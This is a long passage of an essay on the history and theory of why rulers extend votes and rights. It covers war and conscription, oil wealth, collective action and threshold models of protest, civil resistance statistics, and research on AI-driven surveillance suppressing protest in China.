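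For a few weeks the Parisians had the stronger force locally. But Thiers kept control of most of the country and what remained of the army, and Prussia released prisoners of war so that he could enlarge his forces. In late May his troops retook Paris in a week. Estimates of the number of Parisians they killed range from about 6,000 to more than 20,000. The Commune won no concessions, and the city did not have a mayor of its own again until 1977.

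Acemoglu and Robinson write that the Commune forced the French elite to reintroduce votes for all men. This is hard to accept, because universal male suffrage was already in use in February, a month before the rising began, when Frenchmen elected the assembly that supported Thiers.

### Germany, from Bismarck to defeat

By law, Germany had a wider franchise than Britain. From 1871 every man over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the Reichstag could not appoint ministers. Prussia, by far the largest German state, elected its own parliament under a three-class system that gave the biggest taxpayers' votes far more weight. In the countryside, landlords largely controlled how people voted.

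Germany also had the best-organised labour movement in Europe, and its Social Democratic Party was the continent's largest party of the left. The party could threaten strikes and perhaps, one day, a revolution. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, banned its meetings and newspapers from 1878. He then brought in insurance against sickness in 1883 and accidents in 1884, and pensions for disability and old age in 1889. The historian D. G. Williamson, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, writes that the main aim was "to avoid revolution through timely social reform".

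Bismarck's social insurance gave German workers benefits rather than a share in decisions, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for a country with a strong labour movement. It did not win the workers over. His ban on socialist organisations lapsed in 1890, and in 1912 the Social Democrats took about a third of the vote and became the largest party in the Reichstag. They still could not choose the chancellor, and the emperor still commanded the army.

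He lost that command when Germany lost the First World War. Its armies began to collapse on the Western Front in August 1918, and in the autumn sailors at Kiel mutinied rather than put to sea for a last battle. Workers and soldiers set up councils across the country, and the emperor abdicated in November. With army units in revolt and the economy failing, the old elite looked for the transition in which it would lose the least. Women voted for the first time in January 1919, and that year's constitution made the government answerable to parliament.

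The turmoil also frightened the ruling group in neutral Sweden. All Swedish men had been able to vote for one house of parliament since 1909, but the Conservatives used their control of the other to block further reform. They gave way in late 1918, when labour protests at home had grown large enough to make them fear revolution.

Sweden's reform lasted. Germany's new democracy ended in 1933, when Hitler took power, but Bismarck's sickness insurance and pensions survived.

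## When rulers need soldiers, taxpayers and workers

The widest extensions of the vote in European history came at the end of the First World War, which governments had fought with armies of millions. In 1918 and 1919 rulers had good reason to fear revolution, but they had also just spent four years relying on ordinary people to fight, make shells and go hungry. Because rulers had both motives at once, the events of those years can't show which mattered more. Some writers emphasize dependence, which could lead even a ruler who had no fear of revolt to extend the vote.

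### Arms and the people who carry them

The sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument in *General Economic History* (1923), a set of lectures published posthumously. He traced democracy in Greek and medieval cities to the infantry. Disciplined ranks of foot soldiers defeated aristocrats who fought as individual heroes. Cities were then "compelled to secure the cooperation of the non-aristocratic masses", so they armed them, and the masses gained political power as a result. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) begins its own theory with this passage.

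Weber also cared who owned the weapons. A Greek citizen brought his own armour, whereas the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia equipped their soldiers from royal stores. Weber thought this mattered as much as whether a worker owns his tools. A soldier whose weapons and food come from the king has less to bargain with, even if the king needs just as many soldiers.

A man who owns his armour can refuse to fight for a ruler, or he can rebel. George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), was concerned with rebellion. He thought the most urgent question about the new bomb was how hard it would be to make. When the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, he argued, the age tends towards despotism, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. He considered muskets and rifles democratic weapons, because almost anyone could get hold of them, and tanks, battleships and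 bombers tyrannical ones. Only three or four countries had the industry to build the atomic bomb, so it might end up "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt".

Orwell allowed for exceptions, and the end of the European empires was a large one. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later. Such a bomb is hard to use against rebels without destroying what they are fighting over. Orwell also left out the threat to withhold cooperation. Tanks and bombers made an uprising less likely to succeed, but in the 1940s rulers needed millions of factory workers to build them.

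The sociologist Stanislav Andreski linked force and dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of the whole population that a state uses for war. A kingdom of a million people that relies on 5,000 knights has a ratio of 0.5 per cent. If it drafts 100,000 people, the ratio is 10 per cent.

Andreski assumes that people everywhere struggle for wealth, power and prestige. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of the book, he then argues that economic power is derivative and only the ability to compel by violence is basic. Whoever controls the armed forces will therefore end up at the top of society, even if they don't command in person. A small group can hold everyone else down when a few expensive horsemen win battles, but the privileged group has to widen when winning takes most of the adult men,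 because the rulers need the loyalty of men who have weapons. Inequality should therefore fall as the participation ratio rises, other things being equal.

But Andreski didn't think other things were equal. He gave great weight to how easily armed forces can suppress an unarmed population. He also expected growing armies to put more people under a single chain of command. History News Network reads him as saying that modern armies combine mass participation with strict obedience, and that he expected this to increase inequality. He thought improvements in transport and in organised force were making it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the whole world.

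The ratio measures how many people a state uses and doesn't show how many could refuse. Andreski did, however, think that rulers have most to fear from ordinary people's "passive resistance" during a war that threatens the state's existence.

### Votes in exchange for fighting

Conscription can bring a man to the battlefield, but it is harder to make him fight well once he is there. Ticchi and Vindigni built their model on this difficulty. A rich elite rules a country with a foreign enemy, and every soldier decides for himself whether to make an effort. Officers catch only some of the shirkers, who then lose all future government benefits. A soldier will fight if

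λβ(V − V̂) ≥ c.

Here c is the burden of the effort on him, λ is the chance that officers catch him shirking, and β is the weight he puts on the future. V is what he can expect from the future with the benefits, and V̂ is what he can expect without them. If the elite offers no benefits, he has nothing to lose by shirking.

The elite will readily promise soldiers benefits during a war, but it will be tempted to stop paying when peace comes. An example with invented numbers shows when soldiers can believe the promise. Suppose the elite earns 100 a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, which makes all its future income worth 1,000. The soldiers will fight only for benefits that cost the elite 20 a year, or 200 in total when valued the same way. If the elite breaks its promise, they won't fight the next war, and the enemy will win and take a share of everyone's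 income from then on. The chance of another war within a year is one in two just after a war, and falls to one in twenty once a year has passed without one.

| Share of income the enemy would take | Cost to the elite of breaking its promise just after a war | Cost of breaking it in settled peace | What the elite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 28 | Nothing |
| 50% | 265 | 140 | The vote |
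| 80% | 425 | 223 | Benefits without the vote |

With 10 per cent at stake, the elite would rather lose a war than pay 200 to win it. With 50 per cent at stake, it would keep a promise of benefits just after the war, when it would lose 265 by breaking the promise, but not in a long peace. The soldiers can work this out, so they do not believe the promise. They can believe a promise of the vote, because the elite has to grant it while the danger is still high and, in the model, can never take it back. With 80 per cent at stake, even a long peace is dangerous enough that the elite keeps its promise of benefits, so it pays them and stays in control.

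A moderate foreign threat can therefore produce democracy, while a severe one produces only welfare. As with challengers who threaten revolt, the people who need the vote are those whose strength is about to fade. But if fighting takes little effort, the elite never grants the vote, because it can get enough effort by making a small promise that it has reason to keep.

Ticchi and Vindigni find both outcomes in history. Prussia had enemies on several sides and few natural borders. After Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, it abolished serfdom, and in 1814 it made all its subjects liable for five years of service in the army and its reserve and fourteen in the militia. Bismarck later gave the serfs' descendants social insurance, but the elite kept control of the government. Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, conceded the vote to more people. Britain's electorate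 rose from 8 to 21 million in 1918. That year President Wilson urged the Senate to support votes for women as a war measure, while American suffragists threatened to do less war work if women did not get the vote. Latin American states fought few large wars in the twentieth century. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, whom Ticchi and Vindigni quote, writes that the state there "did not need the population, as soldiers or even as future workers".

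War and wider voting rights are less closely linked than they appear. In 1917, with Germany fighting for survival, the emperor promised equal voting in Prussia after the war, although the model implies that welfare should have been enough without voting reform. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands also adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, though all four were neutral. They may have worried about being drawn into the war, but their soldiers had not fought. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, studying many more countries, found only a weak link between war and suffrage. Economist David Pinto also considers the effect of foreign threats less clear than that of threats at home, since a war can strengthen military elites as well as ordinary soldiers (*The Effects of Internal and External Conflict on Democratization Incentives*, 2009).

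A bigger problem is the assumption that the vote is permanent. Republicans argued after the American Civil War that Black men had earned the vote by fighting for the Union, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying it to them because of race. From 1890 the Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to take the vote away from most Black men, and the federal government let them. In 1944 the Supreme Court outlawed whites-only primaries. The *New York Times* reporter Arthur Krock thought the real reason for the ruling was that the country was at war again.

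### The rise and fall of the mass army

Before the railway, nobody could feed an army of millions, because supplies had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit on army size and that missiles later made mass armies less useful. If they are right, rulers' dependence on mass soldiering began and ended for technical reasons that had little to do with people's rights.

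They collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and tested the argument on 443 cases, each covering one country in one year of war. The average wartime army had 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 482,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of population, however, the average army stayed just under 2 per cent for the first three centuries, then rose to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

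Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each country's army before and after three dates. They found no detectable change across the great powers after the French Revolution of 1789, though many scholars credit it with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, when France first made heavy military use of railways, wartime armies were about 2 million soldiers larger and took in another 2.1 per cent of the population. After 1970, around when modern cruise missiles appeared, armies shrank by 1.2 million soldiers and the share of the population serving fell by 2 points, to about where it had been before the railways.

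Dates are weak evidence because many other things changed at the same time, so the study also measured railways directly. Every extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Governments might have built railways because they were planning big wars, but other research suggests that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways rather than lay more track. Controlling for track length removes most of the jump in army size after 1859 but less than half of the jump in the share of the population in the army, so railways don't seem to be the full explanation. The missile result is less certain because few great-power wars have happened since 1970, and nuclear weapons and other long-range arms arrived in the same decades. Leaving out both world wars also changes the estimates noticeably.

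States thus could use millions of soldiers, and wanted to, from the middle of the nineteenth century to late in the twentieth. Much of Europe's extension of the vote happened in that period. But democracy did not weaken as the mass army declined. It should have if citizens had kept the vote only because the army needed them. Britain ended conscription around 1960 and the United States in 1973, and their voters kept the vote. From 1974 democracy spread to southern Europe, then to most of Latin America and to eastern Europe. Those governments still needed taxes and workers, which may be part of the reason.

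### Conscripts without a vote

Dictators and emperors raised mass armies too. Onorato and colleagues call conscription universal when property owners get no exemptions and nobody can pay someone else to serve in their place. By that definition, Japan adopted universal conscription in 1873, Russia in 1874 and Communist China in 1953. Japan did not give all men the vote until 1925. Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, and China's Communist Party has never allowed a competitive national election. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War without giving them any say in who ruled.

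Communist states also kept unusually large forces in peacetime. The *Reason* magazine article *Marxists* (1985) gives Cuba a "force ratio" (the size of its armed forces relative to its population) of 23.5, compared with 6.0 for Argentina, which had invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. On the simplest reading of Andreski, Cubans should have had far more power over their government than Argentines.

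Price theory helps to explain why they did not. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a very large army has to rely on conscription, because paying every soldier what he could earn elsewhere would require ruinous taxes. Conscription is a tax collected in service. A ruler who can punish refusal can pay soldiers far less than it would cost to replace them. A soldier who refuses alone may face a firing squad, and he cannot know how many others would join him.

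Even so, rulers often had to offer something in return. Chinese Communists won over peasant soldiers in the 1940s with land taken from landlords, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, before it made conscription universal. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) shows that evasion of Napoleon's large-scale conscription varied with the geography of France. His government responded by demanding fewer men from the regions where the draft was hardest to enforce, and evasion fell. The young men of those regions had enough leverage to get a lighter burden, but not a parliament that could refuse the emperor soldiers.

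### Revenue from taxpayers and revenue from oil

Taxpayers have an advantage over conscripts because money is easier to hide than a person. Sidgwick argued that rulers could raise more by asking an assembly for consent than by demanding payment. Assemblies that also control spending can make people more willing to lend to the state. Onorato and colleagues found some evidence that states with such assemblies fielded larger armies. Rulers therefore have a selfish reason to share financial decisions with people who have money.

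Oil can remove that reason. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can produce most of a government's income from a small number of wells. The government can then pay for schools and police without finding out what its citizens earn or persuading them to pay tax. But it still depends on those few workers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million. The shah could not replace them in time, and he left the country in January.

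In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil keeps countries undemocratic. He compared oil exports as a share of the economy with democracy scores from 0 to 10, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years before, he found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

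Ross found some support for three explanations of how oil wealth could hinder democracy. Governments with oil taxed less and spent more on patronage, which weakened demands for a say in government. They also spent more on internal security, and oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to come before democracy. Only the low taxes clearly reflect less need for citizens. Spending more on police reduces the threat of overthrow, so even a firm link between oil and dictatorship would not by itself show that rulers share power because they need revenue.

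In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They pointed out that oil states already differed from other states before they produced oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone drilled there. A country may also depend on oil because its rulers governed badly and ruined every other industry. Using data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as its resource income rose. They also compared resource producers with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate how the producers would have developed without them. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and in many of the tests higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

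This seriously weakened Ross's cross-country comparison, but two centuries may be the wrong period to average over. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect of oil to change around that time, and found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democratic afterwards. This fits the theory better, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But the result relies on a few decades of data and on a change in the effect that Ross looked for after seeing the earlier finding.

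In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes separated dictatorships that gave way to democracy from those that fell to another dictator. By comparing each country with itself over time, they found that oil protected rulers mainly from rival dictators, probably because it paid for larger armies and deterred coups. Menaldo still argues that weak states come first and oil dependence follows. The claim that oil has helped existing dictatorships last since the 1970s now has fairly wide support, much more than the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. It did not do so in Norway, which had been a democracy for decades before it found oil. The role of taxation remains unsettled.

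### Better treatment or a share in power?

Workers do not always gain from being needed. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people after 1347 and made the survivors much harder to replace. In England wages rose, despite laws against it, and serfdom faded over the next century or so. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords eventually tied peasants to the land instead. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity gives landlords a reason to enslave workers as well as a reason to pay them, because free workers would be expensive. Whether landlords can enslave them depends on the government and on whether the workers can run away.

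The political sociologist Yagil Levy uses the word "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn the power it gets from military service into civilian rewards, above all rights. He objects that earlier writers treated rights as a reward for sacrifice without explaining why the reward varied so much. Women worked in war industries in both Britain and France between 1914 and 1918, but many British women got the vote in 1918, while French women did not get it until 1944.

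On this evidence, rulers who need people usually have to treat them better, provided those people have some way to refuse to cooperate. Rulers share power much less consistently. They seem to do so only when people can refuse together and have reason to think that any other concession would end with the emergency. Britain in 1918 met these conditions reasonably well, but the Soviet Union never did. An established democracy also seems to suffer less than the theory would suggest when its government no longer needs people as soldiers, at least while it still needs their taxes and work.

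Of all rulers, the Gulf monarchies rely least on their own citizens' taxes and labour. Oil and gas pay for the state, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and American forces help with defence. These rulers don't need their citizens much, so they probably hand out well-paid public jobs partly because citizens could still revolt. The economy does depend on foreign workers, but they get neither that generous pay nor the vote, because an employer can send any one of them home and hire another.

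## How large numbers become a threat, and how surveillance prevents it

One reason for the Gulf monarchs to keep their citizens content is that the citizens far outnumber the police. But large numbers don't give people power until those people overcome the collective action problem, which the revolt arithmetic left out.

### Why each person waits for the others

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A better government benefits everyone who lives under it, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so each person does best by letting others take the risks. Economists call this free riding.

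Suppose five million people would each gain 10,000 from a change of government, and one extra marcher raises the chance of success by one in a million. Each person's expected gain from marching is then 0.01. If marching also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prison term that would cost the marcher 50,000, the expected loss is 50. So each person stays home, and together they forgo 50 billion.

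Olson thought that large groups act mostly when members get something that outsiders don't, or when someone forces people to join. Trade unions have done both, offering sickness benefits to members and posting pickets at the factory gate. Small groups find it easier to act together, because each member has a large stake and the others notice if he is missing. A ruling group is usually small. Ten generals can plan a crackdown in one room, while their five million opponents can't find out how many of them would march.

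Taken literally, the argument predicts fewer revolts than have occurred. Some people will march for very little personal gain, and others will join once they see that the first marchers are safe.

### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when people differ in how many others they must see taking part before they join. He called this number a person's threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80 or 90 others.

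Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

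In general, if a share r of people are already taking part, the share taking part in the next round is F(r), the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 12.2, about 6 people end up rioting, but if it is 12.3, nearly everyone does.

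The same reasoning applies to the threat to withhold labor. Striking with only a few others is dangerous, so Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to wait until more colleagues are on strike before joining than teachers with tenure would.

It also shows which arrests help a ruler most. If police remove the person with threshold 1 from the first crowd, the riot stops at one person, but if they remove the person with threshold 50, there are still 50 rioters. Police who can find the few people who would riot early don't need to frighten the other 98.

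Real crowds are probably less sensitive than this to small changes in the group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave reduces that sensitivity. In Granovetter's second crowd, if one of the two people with threshold 2 joins on impulse, the other sees two rioters and joins too, and the riot spreads to everybody, so a ruler can't safely rely on the absence of one person to prevent a riot.

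### What people hide from one another

People can see how many others are in the street, but not how many would like to be. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this difference. In his model each person has a private preference x, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and chooses which side to support in public. He supports the opposition when

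F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

S is the share of the public, weighted by influence, that a person expects to side with the opposition. F and f are the rewards that the opposition and the government give their supporters, and both grow with the number of supporters. N is the satisfaction he gets from expressing his views honestly. His effect on who wins does not appear because, as Olson said, it is too small to matter to him. Honesty does matter to him, so the people who hate the government most will change sides first.

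In one of Kuran's examples, everyone supports the government in public and will continue to as long as they expect the opposition to have less than 20 per cent support. If some event raises that expectation above 20 per cent, people switch sides until everyone supports the opposition. In another example, a fifth of the population privately want the opposition's whole programme, but nobody says so. Discontent alone does not start a revolution, which may be why a study Kuran cites found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

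Iran is Kuran's main case. In September 1977 the CIA judged the shah's position very secure, but he was gone 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran extended the argument to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, which describes people who hid their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled themselves about the chances of an uprising.

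The theory is better at explaining why revolutions surprise people than at predicting when they will happen. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and afterwards an analyst can always find a set that fits. But if Kuran is even roughly right, p is not a stable feature of a country. It may be close to zero one month and high the next, then fall again when the crowds go home. Powell's condition for a failed deal was this kind of large, fast shift in strength.

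### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

A crowd also needs an occasion to act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens who don't all suffer from the same abuses.

An example with invented numbers shows why two groups may fail to resist a ruler together. Each group earns 8, and the ruler can seize 3 from either of them. Removing him requires both groups to resist, and resisting costs each group 1. If he robs the first group, it has 5 left. It would end up with 4 if it resisted alone and 7 if the second group joined it. But the second group still has its 8 and would drop to 7 by helping, so it has no reason to help unless it expects to be robbed next. The ruler can give it more reason to stand aside by sharing part of what he took.

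If the second group expects its turn to come, giving up 1 now to avoid losing 3 later is worthwhile. Even then, both groups have to recognise the same act as the signal to resist. If one considers the closing of a newspaper an outrage and the other considers it ordinary policing, the ruler can close the newspaper. A constitution is useful even when no court can enforce it, because everyone can learn from it in advance which acts the others will treat as violations. In Weingast's account, officials respect such limits only when it is in their interest, which it is if they expect citizens to react together.

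He applies this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Tories had stood by while Charles II drove their Whig rivals out of town governments. His brother James II then did the same to the Tories, and leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts that no king was allowed to commit, so that both parties would recognize the next offence. William also brought an army of some 15,000 men, so agreement among the English was only part of his strength.

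The people who carry out a ruler's orders face the same problem. An official who refuses to torture a prisoner is in danger if he is the only one, but much safer if his colleagues refuse too. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-publicised human rights laws can change what officials expect of one another when given such an order. On this view, publicising a law can restrain a government even if nobody expects a judge to apply it, at least while the government needs people rather than machines to carry out its orders.

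### How often mass campaigns win

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known attempt to measure how often mass campaigns succeed. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. A little over 100 were mainly nonviolent, and 53 per cent of those succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to size, since many more people will join a march or a boycott than a guerrilla band. Soldiers are also less willing to shoot unarmed people.

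Both explanations fit the threshold models, since more people have low thresholds when joining a campaign requires less of them. The unarmed campaigns were by definition the weaker side in a fight, so both explanations also suggest that the cooperation a movement can withdraw matters more than parity in weapons.

Critics object that each campaign is coded as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, though many were both. Iran's revolution counts as nonviolent, although crowds burned banks and cinemas and armed groups fought the shah's guards in the last days. In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley reported that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004, so some success credited to peaceful protest may be due to the rioting that accompanied it. The data also include only campaigns that drew at least 1,000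 people, so the recorded failures leave out peaceful movements that the police broke up before they reached that size.

The success rates may also partly reflect how strong the governments were, since people may march where the government already looks weak and take up arms where marching would be suicidal. The comparison is good evidence that unarmed people can win, but weaker evidence that an armed movement would double its chances by disarming.

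Chenoweth also noticed that no campaign in the original data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Later work found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. About 6 per cent of Bahrainis joined the protests, but they could not win over soldiers from outside their own communities. The monarchy had recruited many of its security forces abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops.

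Campaigns have since succeeded less often. Waging Nonviolence (2017), summarising an article by Chenoweth, reports that nonviolent campaigns had an average success rate above 50 per cent between 1940 and 2010, and that the rate fell markedly from 2010 to 2016. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* cites later figures from Chenoweth, in which fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the page of Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, covers a narrower set of cases and reports that movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 per cent of the time since 2010.

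In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth argues that the decline began before the pandemic and blames mainly changes in the movements. They have become smaller, with the average campaign's peak participation falling from about 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to about 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. They also rely more on street demonstrations, which people can organise in days through social media, and less on strikes and other refusals to cooperate, which take years to organise.

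This can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even further, and they don't depend on hashtags. Something seems to have helped governments against both kinds of opponent. Chenoweth doubts that it is greater brutality. Governments carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones, and the rate for nonviolent campaigns has been falling. But better policing would also reduce mass killings, because a government that arrests the organisers in time doesn't need a massacre.

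### Stopping a crowd before it forms

In a working paper on how autocrats control information, Talgatova (2026) observes that scholars usually describe a dictator's tools as a menu of censorship, propaganda, surveillance, repression and buying people off. In the threshold models, arrests remove the people who would act first, while censorship hides how many others are angry. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that censors of Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead people to act together, even posts that supported the government.

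Gitmez and Sonin find in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a theoretical model, that propaganda and repression make each other more effective, whereas some economists think dictators use propaganda in place of repression. In the model, propaganda persuades better when opponents face harsher punishment, and the remaining citizens are easier to influence once repression has removed the most sceptical ones.

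Facial recognition makes large crowds less safe to join. Granovetter assumed that joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because the police can catch only so many people. If they can arrest 50 on the spot, they catch half of a crowd of 100 but only one in 200 of a crowd of 10,000. If cameras let them identify a tenth of any crowd and visit those people at home later, the risk stays at one in ten however many people come. Prison space still limits how many people can be jailed, but not how many can be fined or lose their jobs.

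In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveillance technology works in China. They used news reports to count 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

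Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest might be more common in places that were about to buy anyway, so a second estimate used only unrest that local weather helped to predict. It was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method involves random draws, and the median over 100 sets of draws was 0.24.

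It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest bought the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people into the streets. Where the police had built up one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had built up both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the police software reduced the effect, rather than local government being more modern in general.

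Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new ones worked at desks. That makes a government somewhat less dependent on patrolmen who might refuse to act against a crowd.

The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is random, prefectures choose whether to buy AI, and those that invest in facial recognition may also be cracking down in ways the study doesn't measure. News reports may miss protests that the government has hidden, though Beraja and colleagues found similar counts in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The data end before police could use large language models to read messages at scale, so the results are a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

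### What phones do for protesters

Technology also helps protesters, and some of the evidence for this is just as good. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which the spread of social media helped protest movements. In one of them, Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests over the December 2011 parliamentary election. A city with 10 per cent more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest. VK did not make people more hostile to the government, so it probably worked by helping those who were already hostile find each other.

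Phones also record what officials do. *Open-source information and repression* (Oechslin 2025) starts from the observation that government wrongdoing is more likely to leave public traces as smartphones and drones spread. In Weingast's terms, a video of a beating can show everyone the same violation at the same time.

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 of them on the first day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Activists then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead an interim government, and the former chief justice they favoured took office. Nepal's police, however, had far weaker surveillance than China's.

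In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down Chinese city killed at least ten people, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against pandemic restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the economic damage also gave it reason to do so. It did not give the protesters a share in its decisions. Police used phone records and cameras to trace people who had taken part. This surveillance made further protests much harder to hold, though it had not prevented the first ones.

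### What a feared ruler cannot find out

The political scientist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression can leave a dictator less safe, because frightened people stop saying what they think. He called this the dictator's dilemma. It follows from Kuran's theory, in which people who hide their opinions from the secret police also hide them from the ruler.

A ruler who can't tell when a revolt is coming loses more than one who can. Suppose he loses 5 by putting troops on the streets, which always stops a revolt, and 100 if a revolt goes unopposed. If the chance of a revolt is one in ten, he should call out the troops every time and lose 5, although nine times out of ten they aren't needed. If he knew when a revolt was coming, he would lose only 0.5 on average. If he doesn't know and the chance is one in fifty, he does better to leave the troops in barracks and accept an average loss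 of 2.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues 2024, published as an article in 2025) examines this choice in a formal model. When a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. He must then either mobilise his forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back when the danger may be real. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues accept that this dilemma exists, but argue that he can ease it by holding elections in which opponents may run but can't compete on equal terms. He can learn from the results how much discontent there is. In the published version, such elections can allow more repression, because a ruler with another source of information loses less by frightening people.

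In an earlier version, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears entirely if the ruler can adjust punishments finely enough to produce exactly the amount of self-censorship he wants. Few rulers have such control, and the later version is more believable for dropping this claim. Censorship raises a similar difficulty. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, Gehlbach and colleagues find that censorship makes propaganda more effective but blocks information the government needs when deciding whether to repress.

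Elections are a risky way for a ruler to learn how much opposition he faces, because the public learns it too. Every hidden opponent can learn from a bad result for the government how many others there are, which in Kuran's model is enough to start a revolution. A ruler would much prefer to find out alone, and reading private messages and tracking purchases might let him do that. AI makes this easy to do for millions of people.

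So far there is little evidence that this solves the problem. In the Chinese data, police bought AI mostly after unrest, and purchases rose only slightly beforehand, which suggests that the police anticipated little of it. People who know that someone reads their messages will also write what the reader wants to see. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and they reported much discontent. Some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway on 9 October 1989. The forces waiting for them did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

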